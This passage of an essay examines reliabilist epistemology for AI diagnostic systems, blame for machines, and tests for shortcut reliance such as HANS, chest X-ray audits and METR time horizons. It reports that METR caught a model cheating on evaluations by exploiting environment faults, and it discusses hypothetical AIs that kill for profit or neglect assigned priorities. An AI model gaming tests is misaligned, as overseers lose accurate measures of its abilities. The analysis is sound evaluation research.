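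One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend. A prisoner can't tell the program about extenuating circumstances. Even if a certain share of 10,000 similar prisoners will be arrested again, that figure doesn't explain why this prisoner would be. Vallor and Wu therefore recommend a "wrapper" of human procedures around the model, so that people can challenge its outputs and someone is accountable for the result.

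Suppose C outputs "healthy" and the doctor sends a patient home. C gave that output because there was no marker on his film. He could reasonably object to that reason, but neither he nor the doctor knows it. With detector A, he could ask a radiologist to look at the same lungs, and the radiologist might disagree. With C, a right to complain will help him only if it leads to new evidence, such as a laboratory test.

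Vallor and Wu go too far when they claim that reliabilism about a black box leaves no room for such challenges. The doctor can respond to an objection even if the model can't, and a reliabilist who accepts defeaters will say that she must. Their argument is strongest against hospitals that act on outputs automatically.

An action can also be morally justified when the corresponding belief is not. If an epidemic reaches a hospital that has only detector B, the hospital may be right to isolate everyone B classifies as ill until better tests arrive. Its doctors would still not be justified in believing that any particular one of those patients is ill, because B is too unreliable.

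## Whether the system itself can be justified or blamed

So far the doctor has held the belief, and any blame has gone to her, her hospital or the developers. But people say a model "thinks" a patient is ill, and some philosophers take this literally. If detector C had beliefs, a reliabilist could ask whether they were justified. And if a machine can be at fault, perhaps C deserves some of the blame when it misses an infection.

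### What a system would need in order to have beliefs

A belief represents the world as being a certain way. According to Millière and Buckner, theories of representation largely agree that a state inside a system represents a feature only if the state carries information about that feature and the system uses the information to guide what it does. For example, a language model that continues the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" has to choose "are" over "is". Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity whether the subject is singular or plural. A successful probe shows that the information is present, and researchers can show that the model uses it if erasing it makes the model choose the wrong verbs.

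A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Suppose flies trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees occasionally do too. If the state meant whatever triggered it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. Many philosophers therefore appeal to the state's function, so that it means "fly" if evolution or learning preserved it for detecting flies. In a neural network, training could supply the function, and perhaps the designers' intentions could too.

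In C, one internal state responds to the marker and determines the output. If that state means "there is a marker", it is accurate on every film. If it means "this patient is ill", it is wrong about 100 of the 2,000 patients in Hospital One. Training preserved the state because it predicted the label "ill", which favours the second meaning. But the state predicted that label only by registering the marker, so the training history doesn't clearly settle what the state represents.

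A further difficulty is that language models first learn by predicting text, so the function of their internal states might be to track words rather than the things the words describe. Millière and Buckner report one answer from Mollo and Millière, who argue that later training on human preferences can give some of these states the function of tracking the world.

A model can represent something without believing it. On the simple definition that Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) start from in *Defining Knowledge*, a model believes a statement if it gives that statement high confidence compared with the alternatives. They take a stricter definition from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, which also requires the model to believe whatever follows from the statement and nothing that implies its falsehood. When they tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, it answered that platypuses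 are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. On the stricter definition, it therefore didn't believe that platypuses are mammals.

That standard would probably disqualify many people. Someone who knows about the platypus may still say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning only that they generally don't. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, either.

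Sceptics deny that language models mean anything. Bender and Koller, whom Millière and Buckner discuss, argue that training on text alone leaves out the connection between language and the world. Lederman and Mahowald suggest instead that if ascribing beliefs and intentions gives the most tractable explanation of a model's behaviour, the model has them. Not every system passes this "interpretationist" test. Suppose a language model reads that a patient is allergic to penicillin, then avoids the drug in her treatment plan, warns the pharmacist and corrects a colleague's note. Saying that it believes she is allergic explains all three actions. But the rule "output 'ill' when there is a marker" already predicts everything C does, so ascribing a belief to C explains nothing further.

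### Assessing outputs without ascribing belief

A more cautious option is to assess the output without attributing beliefs to the system. Lederman and Mahowald mainly view language models as a cultural technology whose outputs get their meaning from the human writing the models learned from. A sentence in a printed encyclopedia can be true or false even though the book has no beliefs, and the same could hold for the word "ill" on a detector's screen.

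This is enough for most of the comparisons between the three detectors. We can count how often their outputs are true and find out which features they depend on. Sosa's notion of aptness carries over too, because he applies it to an archer's shots, which aren't beliefs. We can't call an output justified in Goldman's sense, since his theory is about beliefs. We can only say that a reliable process produced it, though this limit seems to matter little for an X-ray detector.

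### A survey of philosophers and computer scientists

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, reached through mailing lists and contacts at other universities. About half (50.4%) identified as philosophers and 36.2% as computer scientists. The respondents read an invented story in which forensic and DNA analysis proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated five definitions of knowledge from 1 to 5. They also answered questions about whether non-human entities can know anything, whether knowledge needs a separate definition for them, and whether language models have knowledge. The remaining answers to the last two questions below were "undecided", "unclear" or similar.

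| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do large language models have knowledge now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could they have knowledge in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

The philosophers agreed most often with the definition of knowledge as the product of intellectual virtue (62%), and 57% of the computer scientists also agreed with it. Fewer philosophers (47%) but the same share of computer scientists (57%) agreed that knowledge is justified true belief. The groups differed more over whether true belief is enough for knowledge, with 52% of the computer scientists agreeing that it is and 49% of the philosophers disagreeing.

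The sample is small. Eleven per cent of the philosophers is about six respondents, all of them volunteers, and their answers concern models from 2024 or earlier. Fierro and colleagues conclude that language models have the potential to "know" in some sense, but by their own percentages only about 37% of the philosophers and computer scientists together said so. The survey also asked about knowledge, not belief or justification. A philosopher who answered "no" might have thought that models have no beliefs or that they form beliefs unreliably, which are very different reasons for a reliabilist.

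### Justification for the system's own states

If a system has beliefs, process reliabilism can easily count them as justified. Goldman's basic principle requires a suitable history, and doesn't require that the believer be conscious or able to give reasons. At the 90% threshold used earlier, both A and C would have justified beliefs in Hospital One.

C would even have an advantage over the doctor. If the doctor learns only that C relies on a marker, she loses her justification. C can't process this information, and it has no other reliable process available that would have led it to drop the belief, so its beliefs would stay justified even after everyone in the hospital had stopped trusting it. A reliabilist could accept this, as some do with Norman the clairvoyant, but it makes C's justification look like little more than a high success rate. A language model that can read the warning is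 more like the doctor. If it reads that the marker is suspect and keeps relying on it, the warning can defeat its justification.

For a virtue reliabilist, the competence has to be the system's own. A is therefore easier to assess than when the doctor was the believer, because A itself reads the lungs. C is competent at finding markers, so it could have apt beliefs about markers but not about illness. Some of B's correct beliefs might be apt, though the earlier doubts about noisy detectors still apply.

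Fierro and colleagues' version of the virtue theory is more demanding, since it requires that a concern for truth alone cause the belief. It is hard to say what that would mean for a network. They also mention a more practical method, which Biran and colleagues used in 2024. It excludes from the count any fact that a model can predict correctly without a critical part of the input, on the grounds that the model is guessing. C guesses about every patient by that standard, because it would give the same answer with the lungs covered.

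### What blaming a machine could mean

Blaming a doctor can mean attributing a fault to her, such as carelessness, or holding her to account by demanding an explanation, resenting what she did or punishing her. It can also mean trying to get her to act differently next time. Developers already do something like this when they penalise a model's wrong answers in training, and they needn't think the model deserves it.

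In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that some AI systems can deserve blame in what philosophers call the attributability sense, meaning that a fault can be attributed to them. In their opening example, Abegail steps on your foot because somebody pushed her, and Babila steps on it because she wants to hurt you. The pain is the same, but only Babila's act expresses a bad "quality of will", which depends on what she cares about. It is therefore fitting to call her cruel and to disapprove.

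Travis is a hypothetical taxi driver who cares only about profit. On a dark, narrow lane he sees a man lying in the road. His passengers aren't looking, stopping would take time, and nobody will find out, so he drives over the man. Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal is also to maximise profit. It detects the man, calculates that driving on is the most efficient option, and drives over him. If Travis is to blame because he is indifferent to the man's life, Tesber seems to be to blame as well.

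Altehenger and colleagues use a theory from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder to show that "indifferent" is more than a metaphor here. On this theory, an agent is blameworthy for an action if it acted because it desires something bad or lacks a desire for something good. The desire must be intrinsic, meaning that the agent wants the thing for its own sake. So Tesber must be able to have intrinsic desires, lack the relevant good one, and have run the man over because of that lack.

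Whether Tesber can have desires depends on what desires are. If a desire is a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring something about, or a state whose function is to produce such behaviour, Tesber seems to desire profit. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that to desire something is to have a learning system in which representing that thing makes a positive learning signal more likely. For example, Louis desires smiles if Ella's smile at a correct dance step produces a signal that makes him more likely to repeat the step. Tesber could learn from profit in the same way. The answer depends on whether machines can feel anything only if desires are dispositions to feel pleasure. Altehenger and colleagues leave open whether machines can feel.

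Tesber plainly lacks an intrinsic desire to avoid killing people. The argument that this lack explains its behaviour relies on an analogy with a failed harvest. The crops would have survived if the rains had come, and also if aliens had brought eternal life to every creature on Earth. Only the missing rain explains the failure, because rain could easily have come. Similarly, Tesber's programmers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing, and it would then have stopped.

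### Objections

Altehenger and colleagues also use this last step to answer the objection that dogs and toddlers would be blameworthy too, since they also lack moral desires. They reply that biology keeps a dog or a toddler from easily having such a desire. But this makes Tesber's blameworthiness depend on how easily someone could have built it differently. A taxi with the same goals but a design that was very hard to change would not be blameworthy for the same act. The ease of the change seems a better reason to blame the programmers, which Altehenger and colleagues' view allows but doesn't require.

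Hakli and Mäkelä object that engineers give robots their goals, so robots resemble manipulated people. Altehenger and colleagues answer that Travis is ruthless whether a bad childhood or evil neuroscientists made him so, although his history might make it unfair to punish him. This is a good answer as long as blame only means attributing a fault to someone.

*Robots to Blame?* objects more broadly that blaming robots violates the rational constraints on blame and on related attitudes such as resentment and forgiveness, and that it is morally wrong in itself. This objection counts most heavily against holding machines to account. The blame that Altehenger and colleagues defend consists only of a negative moral evaluation and disapproval, without resentment or any claim that the machine deserves to suffer, so their conclusion is less startling than it sounds. Calling Tesber ruthless goes beyond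 calling a knife dangerous, since Tesber pursues a goal, but it doesn't imply that Tesber is answerable for anything.

### Blame for a shortcut and blame for an erratic reading

Detector C is a poor candidate even for this modest kind of blame. It has one fixed response to each film and doesn't choose among ways of reaching a goal. In training, a separate program compared its outputs with the labels, so C never had to represent success. It doesn't learn after training.

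A better test is a second taxi that has a strong intrinsic desire to avoid killing people, but recognises them by their reflective jackets because everyone in its training pictures wore one. It meets a man without a jacket, classifies him as a shadow and drives over him. It kills him because of this shortcut, not because it lacks the desire to avoid killing people, so on Arpaly and Schroeder's principle it isn't blameworthy. Nor is a third taxi that has the same desire but looks for the shape of a body so erratically that it misses one person in four.

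So a cue-driven error doesn't show what a system cares about, though it does show more than what the training data contained. Two networks can learn from the same films and come to rely on different features, and a network that relies on the marker will go wrong on the next conflict case, whatever caused that reliance. The reply about Travis's childhood applies here too, since the origin of a disposition doesn't make it any less the system's own. The fault is in the system's competence at telling who is ill, not in its will.

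We can predict less from one of B's errors than from one of C's. If B's mistakes are random, one missed infection is weak evidence about any other patient, and we can learn how erratic B is only from its record over many films. Once we know that C missed an infection because there was no marker, we can predict its answer for every other unmarked patient.

Either kind of error could become blameworthy if the system had some sign of the danger and disregarded it. This seems likelier for the erratic taxi. Its readings might flicker between "person" and "shadow", and if it registered this but kept up its speed to save time, a lack of concern for people would help to explain the collision. The taxi that relies on jackets might be confidently wrong, with no such warning. But a shortcut can also express indifference. A system that can read lungs but uses the marker because it aims to finish quickly,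 despite having information that the marker misleads, would be much closer to Tesber.

### Whether blaming a machine has a point

Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* that blaming a machine would do some good even if no machine deserves blame. In their view, this gives us a reason to do it, though other reasons may outweigh it. They don't rely on retribution, because they reject the idea that harming the guilty is good in itself and doubt that blame could harm a system that probably feels nothing.

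Blame could change a machine's behaviour if the machine learned from it, or if a supervisor reprogrammed the machine in response. Blame also has benefits that don't depend on its affecting the machine. When people condemn long-dead slaveholders, they protest, show one another their values, and sharpen their own moral judgement. Blame also helps people decide whom and what to rely on. Altehenger and Menges imagine an AI system that replaces a butler and is supposed to put the staff plan first. When it starts neglecting the plan to search the internet for bargains, its users stop relying on it, much as an employer would stop relying on a careless butler.

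Their examples mostly involve wrong priorities, such as a car putting a quick journey above pedestrians' safety. C has no such priority to protest against. Using blame to correct C could also backfire. In Hospital One, praising every right answer and blaming every wrong one would reward the marker rule 19 times for each time it was penalised. Useful feedback would have to concentrate on the conflict cases, which somebody could select only if they knew about the marker.

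Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming a machine may distract people from the designer or company at fault. They reply that when this happens, we should sometimes blame only the people. They add that in other cases no person is blameworthy, or a victim needs support at once while the culprit is out of reach. The worry about distraction is serious for C, because its developers could have tested it in another hospital.

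### Experiments on blaming machines

There is some evidence that blame shifts in this way. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies in which a total of 628 participants read about driving, medical and military cases where harm involved a human and a machine, both acting autonomously. In the first two studies, participants blamed agents that violated a norm more than agents that followed one, and the size of this effect did not differ between humans and machines. In the third, participants who blamed one agent more tended to blame the other less, whichever was the machine. If people reason like this about C, anger at the detector could reduce the blame they assign to a careless doctor.

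*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) describes two experiments, with 780 participants, about an AI triage system that wrongly gives a patient low priority, causing the patient's death. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, a nurse, the hospital's IT staff who designed it, and the hospital's board. In the first experiment, the nurse either had to authorise each decision, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. The system's rating hardly changed across these arrangements. The ratings for the nurse, IT staff and board were similar in the first two arrangements but differed in the third, most of all for the nurse.

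The second experiment comes closest to varying the reason for the error. *In the loop, out of sync* gave some participants a description of a system that met two requirements, and others a description of one that did not. The system had to respond reliably to the reasons that the people involved would consider decisive, and its behaviour had to be traceable to someone who understood its abilities and limits. A shortcut like C's violates the first requirement. Not meeting the two requirements made no significant difference to the ratings of the system or the nurse, but it shifted blame towards the IT staff and the board. These effects were modest, explaining about 2% and 3% of the variance that other factors left unexplained.

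The experiment changed both requirements together, so it can't show whether participants objected to the system following the wrong reasons or to nobody understanding it. It also didn't include a system that followed the right reasons erratically. Meier and colleagues also mention no comparison between reasons for a machine's error in the summary of their studies. To find out whether people blame a system differently for using a shortcut than for being unreliably competent, an experimenter would have to keep the death and the system's success rate the same, and tell one group that the system had followed a marker and another that it had misread the lungs.

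## Testing what a system does when the cue is changed or removed

An ordinary accuracy test in Hospital One can't distinguish detectors A and C, because both score 95%. A larger sample of the same kind would measure the two scores more precisely, but they would still be equal. The detectors differ most on conflict cases, where the marker points to the wrong answer. Only one film in twenty is a conflict case, so a random sample of 20 films has a 36% chance of containing none.

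A tester can instead use films from another source, change only the marker or only the lungs, cover the lungs, or run the detector several times on the same film. The table gives the scores the invented detectors would get if A and C always gave the same answer to the same film and B's mistakes varied independently from one run to the next. Half the patients are ill, and A and B have no useful information when the lungs are covered.

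| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| New films from Hospital One | 95% | 75% | 95% |
| Films from Hospital Two | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| Films with the marker switched to point the wrong way | 95% | 75% | 0% |
| Hospital One films with the lungs covered | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Majority of five runs in Hospital One | 95% | 90% | 95% |

These predictions are easy to make because we know how each detector works. With a real system, researchers have to infer the feature from the scores, and more than one explanation may fit.

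### Data from another source

To test whether a system relies on a spurious feature, researchers can try it on cases where the feature may no longer correlate with the right answer. The Covid-19 detectors did much worse on such cases.

A more recent study shows how hard such a drop can be to interpret. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) audited eight systems on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a film shows pneumonia. Five were vision-language models, which take an image and a question, two were language models given only the question, and one was an image classifier given only the film. One of the text-only models, MedGemma-27B-text, correctly answered 91.8% of the questions in one set but only 47.1% of those from a separate collection, CheXpert.

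The change of hospital had little to do with MedGemma-27B-text's lower score on CheXpert, although the drop looks like a shortcut failing in a new hospital. The model answered "yes" to nearly 93% of the questions about whether a finding was present. In the first set the finding was always present, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Lotfinia and colleagues also tested the model on 1,400 questions about films from the same family of datasets as the first set, 650 of which had "yes" as the right answer. It scored 46.4% on those, about the same as on CheXpert, so a different mix of right answers was enough to produce the drop.

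Data from another source usually differ in many ways at once, so a drop in the score shows that the earlier score depended on something about the first source but does not show what. A steady score can also mislead. LLaVA-Med-7B, one of the vision-language models, ignored the image in both collections, so its behaviour carried over perfectly. C's behaviour would also carry over perfectly to a hospital with the same labelling habits as Hospital One.

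Whether data count as outside data also depends on the system. Lotfinia and colleagues had fitted their image classifier on CheXpert X-rays, so CheXpert was familiar data for that classifier alone. Developers can also turn outside data into familiar data without meaning to. Grote and colleagues stress that a test set gives an unbiased estimate only if nobody has used it to choose the model. If C's developers keep adjusting it and retesting it in Hospital Two until it passes, they need a third hospital to find out whether it works.

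Grote and colleagues also describe "performativity", in which using a model changes the cases it is given. Suppose the nurses in Hospital One stop marking the films of coughing patients because the new detector seems to make the marks unnecessary. C then loses its cue, and no test before installation could have measured the effect.

A reliabilist can use outside data to measure a system's success rate on more cases, but can't determine from those data whether the cases should count when judging the system's reliability.

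### Changing only the cue or only the target

A matched pair consists of two inputs that differ in one respect. A competent system should give both the same answer if only the cue differs, and different answers if only the target differs. The test that swapped the laterality markers on two Covid-19 films changed only the cue.

The best-known test built on this idea uses natural language inference, in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A program can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. With the second method, it would also wrongly answer "yes" if the first sentence were "The actor was paid by the judge".

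McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were using this rule and two narrower versions of it. MNLI, the standard training set, contained few counterexamples. Under the narrowest version, a model answers "yes" when the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first. That answer was correct in 1,004 of the 1,062 training examples where the rule applied, or about 95%, which happens to be how often the marker matched the illness in Hospital One.

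McCoy and colleagues therefore used templates to generate 30,000 sentence pairs, called HANS. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. The team chose words that made every sentence plausible, since otherwise a model could have rejected a sentence like "The book read the student" without comparing it with the other sentence in the pair. They tested four models, including BERT, a leading language model of the time, and also gave part of HANS to 95 people recruited online.

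| | MNLI test | HANS, rule gives the right answer | HANS, rule gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 4–16% |
| Online participants | 92% (from another study) | 75% | 77% |
| BERT retrained with similar examples | 84% | 100% | 100% |

BERT's scores on the two halves of HANS show that it was mostly following the rules. From its average over the whole set, about 55%, a reader might conclude only that it understood the sentences a little better than chance. The people, like detector B, made many mistakes but made them about equally often in both halves, so McCoy and colleagues conclude that the rules probably didn't cause those mistakes.

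Retraining BERT with 30,000 extra examples built from the same templates made its HANS score perfect but raised its score on the ordinary test only from 84.1% to 84.4%. So a model that followed the rules and one that didn't got almost the same score on the ordinary test.

It is less clear that retraining gave BERT a grasp of grammar, since a test measures less once developers train for it. When the team left some sentence types out of the extra training, BERT did well on some of those types and badly on others. Before retraining, it was right about every passive sentence whose correct answer was "yes". After retraining without that type, it got them all wrong, probably because the correct answer for every passive it did see was "no". On another group's comparison sentences, the fully retrained model improved from 28% to 73% on short examples where the rule fails, but only from 26% to 33%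 on long ones.

BERT may have had information about grammar even when it originally failed on HANS. An earlier study had found that BERT was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Yet it scored 0% on HANS pairs that only swap the subject and object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training set had not made clear how to use information about grammar for inference. In the terms used earlier, HANS measured BERT's performance directly and its competence only indirectly.

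In the 2026 audit, Lotfinia and colleagues applied similar reasoning to models newer than BERT. They kept the question the same and replaced the film with another patient's. One replacement film had the same correct answer as the original, and the other had the opposite answer. They counted how many of a system's initially correct answers changed after each swap.

LLaVA-Med-7B never changed an answer, because it answered "yes" whatever the film showed. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15% of its correct answers when the right answer changed and 13.6% when it didn't, so its changes depended little on whether the right answer had changed. The other three vision-language models and the image classifier changed 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the right answer changed, and 18% to 26% when it didn't. They clearly used the image, but they often kept their old answer when it was no longer right.

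The averages hide large differences between medical conditions. These four systems changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of the four changed only 2% to 6%. So a system can be competent at detecting one condition while its answers about another barely depend on the film.

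Swapping whole films can show that a system uses the image, but not which part it uses. C uses only the marker. Suppose a hospital runs this test on C with films from Hospital One, and C's errors fall equally on ill and healthy patients. When the right answer changes, the marker usually changes too, so C changes 95% of its correct answers. When the right answer stays the same, C changes 5%. The difference is 90 percentage points, the same as A's, compared with 50 for B and 42 for the best system in the study.

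Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that films with different findings may also differ in medical devices or in how technicians took them. When the team compared only films taken from the same direction, the difference for the systems that used the image was between 16 and 34 points, so direction can't account for all of it. A stricter test would be to edit one film so that only the disease appeared or disappeared.

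*Medical-Checklist* (2026) changes the words instead of the image. It pairs each medical image with a correct caption and a copy in which a random medical term replaces one of the original terms. The difference between these captions is closer to a minimal change than the difference between two patients' films. However, a random term can make a caption sound odd, and a model might reject it for that reason without using the image. HANS avoided this problem by controlling for plausibility, and running a text-only model on the same caption pairs could partly check for it.

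Matched changes bear most directly on safety, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. But the changed case has to be one that could easily have happened, and only some of the cases in HANS qualify. People swap subject and object in ordinary speech, but hardly anyone would write "The judge by the actor stopped the banker". An error on a sentence like that reveals the rule a model follows, but doesn't make its answers about ordinary sentences unsafe.

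### Taking away the evidence

If C still scores 95% with the lungs covered, its score can't depend on the lungs. Researchers can test a system that answers questions about images in the same way, by leaving out the image.

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined six sets of multiple-choice questions about medical images. They list several cues that can lead to the right answer without the intended finding, including the wording of the options, the patient's written history, text or arrows on the image, and visible equipment. They combine removal with "matched repairs", which take out a cue but keep the medical question and its correct answer. They conclude that a good score on such questions isn't enough to show that a model reasons from images, but warn that their results don't mean models never use the images.

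In the chest X-ray audit, the text-only MedGemma-27B-text scored 55.3% over all 2,548 questions, better than LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%), which both received the X-rays. Its score was only slightly above the 52% that a program would get by always answering "no", but it shows that a vision-language model's accuracy may not depend on the images at all. For the questions whose answer depended on the X-ray, Lotfinia and colleagues used balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on "yes" and "no" cases, which is 50% for any constant answer. On this measure, the text-only model scored 53.0%, and the best vision-language model, Gemma-4-26B, scored 63.4%.

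A separate text-only model shows how well a system can do from the questions alone. Removing the image from a model that normally gets one is harder to interpret, because the result depends on what the model does when it has no evidence. When the team replaced every film with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three vision-language models that used images answered "no" to every question about a finding that they answered at all. They therefore kept exactly those correct answers that had been "no". A test with more questions whose correct answer was "no" would have made the same models look less dependent on the image.

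One of the three, Qwen3-VL-32B, kept 64% of its correct answers when it received no image, but changed 48% of its correct answers when it received a film with the opposite finding. The first result alone might have suggested that it mostly ignored the films. A model's answers without a film are therefore weak evidence about how it used the film when it had one. Similarly, in a study of Italian medical questions that Lotfinia and colleagues cite, replacing the images with a blank lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 27.9%, but lowered that of three other models by only 2.4% to 8.5%. Part of this difference could come from how the models guess.

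In Hospital One, covering the lungs wouldn't distinguish C from an invented variant of A that reads the lungs whenever they are visible and follows the marker only when they aren't. Both would score 95% on complete films and 95% with the lungs covered, even though the variant's answers about complete films depend on the lungs. Films with a switched marker would tell them apart, because the variant would still be right 95% of the time and C would always be wrong.

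Lotfinia and colleagues also covered only part of the film. For 452 questions, radiologists had marked the region that showed the finding. With that region blacked out, the four systems that used images changed between 6% and 34% of their correct answers. With a black rectangle of the same size in a far corner instead, they changed between 1% and 10%. All four changed more answers when the rectangle hid the marked region, so that region did affect their answers.

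However, the low figures don't show that the systems relied on something irrelevant. Two radiologists read some of the same altered films, with instructions to judge from whatever remained visible. When the rectangle hid the region, one changed 38% of their correct answers and the other only 13%. Some diseases leave signs in several places, so a skilled reader can use the signs that remain visible. Two raters also checked whether the 120 marked regions covered the finding's main location. One judged that only 58 did, and the other only 47.

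For a virtue reliabilist, a removal test can show that an answer doesn't manifest a given competence. If the lungs aren't visible, a correct answer can't be due to an ability to read them. But doctors use answers given when the lungs are visible, and the test is less informative about those, as the variant of A shows.

### Running the same case again

Repetition separates a system that is erratic from one that is consistently wrong. Suppose that each run of B has a probability p of being right, independently of the others. The majority of five runs is right if at least three of them are, which has the probability

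10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 0.75, the three terms are about 0.264, 0.396 and 0.237, so the majority is right about 90% of the time. C gives the same answer in all five runs, so voting doesn't change its scores.

A also gives the same answer every time, so repetition doesn't distinguish it from C. Improvement from voting doesn't prove that a detector uses the right feature either. A detector that follows the marker but often misreads it at random would also improve, and would approach 95% in Hospital One without responding to the lungs.

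The calculation also assumes that every film is equally hard for B. Suppose instead that B is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the films and 15% of the time on the rest, where an old scar looks like an infection. Its average is still 75%. The vote raises its accuracy to about 99% on the first group but lowers it to about 3% on the second, so overall accuracy is only about 80%.

Real errors tend to follow this second pattern. METR measures how well AI systems complete long tasks, mainly in software. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes running an agent based on GPT-5 several times on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A vote across runs could change the agent's score only on the tasks with mixed results,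 and would lower it on any of those where the agent usually failed.

Repeated runs of the same system share most of what causes errors, because they use the same trained parameters and the same input and differ mainly in random choices. Five different detectors trained on the same films might not be independent either, since all five could have learned to follow the marker.

Rewording the question varies the input a little more. In the chest X-ray audit, Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the test of the marked region with questions phrased as a radiologist would phrase them. When the region was hidden, Gemma-4-26B changed 28% of its correct answers, compared with 30% under the original wording, and MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 37%, compared with 34%. The similar rates suggest that the models' dependence on the region wasn't due to one phrasing. But rewording can expose only a reliance on wording.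 A version of C that answered questions would pass, because the marker stays on the film however someone phrases the question.

Repeated runs therefore give evidence about safety as well as average reliability, because disagreement between runs on the same film is a sign that the next answer could easily be wrong. Agreement among all five runs doesn't make a belief safe, since C would also give the same answer every time on a conflict case.

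### Time horizons and the successes that count

A single figure for a system's ability conceals how reliably the system exercises it. METR's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. It estimates the probability of success on a task of length t with a curve

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), h is the 50% horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 2, it is half as long as the 50% horizon. If β is 0.6, it is only about a tenth as long.

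Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, is close to the second case. In a post on its statistical methods, METR (2026) put the model's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and the post's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. At the 90% threshold used for the detectors, the same curve would give a horizon of less than 20 minutes. That last figure is rough because the curve fits short tasks badly.

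Models sometimes fail tasks that should be very easy, and these failures affect the whole curve relating success rate to task length. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Someone who wants to rely on the model for a particular task therefore learns little from the 50% horizon alone.

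The result also depends on which successes count. In an evaluation published in June, METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent setup. METR defines cheating as getting a better score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
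|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated removes all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The highest figure is far beyond the range that METR thinks its tasks can measure reliably.

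The same choice arises for the mixed detector that reads the lungs on 60% of films and follows the marker on the rest. If every correct answer counts, it scores 95% in Hospital One, which is its overall success rate there. If we leave out the films on which it follows the marker, it still scores 95%, which is its accuracy when it reads the lungs. If we count those films as failures, it scores 57%, which is the share of all films it gets right by reading the lungs.

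A virtue reliabilist has good reason to exclude a success gained by cheating, because it doesn't manifest the ability the task was meant to test. But counting the run as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task without the exploit. To find out, someone would have to close the loophole and run the task again.

### Failures with an unrelated cause

A competent system can fail any of these tests without relying on a shortcut. If someone edits the marker on a film and leaves a visible edge around it, A might misread the film because such edges are new to it, and the tester might wrongly conclude that it relies on markers. A control edit elsewhere on the film helps to rule this out, as with the random patches in the Covid-19 study and the black rectangles in the corner, but the control has to be well chosen. When Lotfinia and colleagues moved the rectangle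 from the corner to a comparable part of the body, often the same place on the other side, the rectangle changed more answers, but it may have hidden real evidence of diseases that affect both lungs.

Automatic scoring can also create failures. In the same audit, a shorter version of the question left out the instruction to reply with one word. Mistral-Small-4-119B then mostly wrote explanations that hit the length limit before reaching an answer. LLaVA-Med-7B mostly returned nothing, and the few answers the scoring program found came from sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number", where the program counted the abbreviation "No." as the answer "no".

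Lotfinia and colleagues checked whether a length limit had hidden an ability. Another model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, had failed to give a final answer to 152 questions, nearly always because it ran out of space. With four times as much space, it answered almost all of them, but its overall accuracy rose only from 40.7% to 41.5%, so the limit had not caused its low score.

Declining to answer can be the best response. The text-only MedGemma-27B-text declined to answer 251 questions about whether a sentence described the film, and requested the image instead. Lotfinia and colleagues excluded missing answers from the main scores and reported them separately, so that a model didn't lose marks for declining to answer when it lacked the evidence. Counting every missing answer as wrong would have lowered MedGemma-27B-text's overall score from 55.3% to 49.8%.

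METR tries to catch such problems before the main test by running the model on a small separate set of tasks and adjusting the software around it to deal with spurious failures. After the main test, it checks whether the model had enough room to finish. Human participants need similar checks. McCoy and colleagues discarded 105 of their 200 online participants for failing very simple control questions. The remaining participants scored 76% on HANS, while three language experts scored 97%. Without the experts' scores, the participants' errors might have suggested that the sentences were too hard for anyone to judge reliably.

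## Testing what happens inside the system and what it says about its reasons

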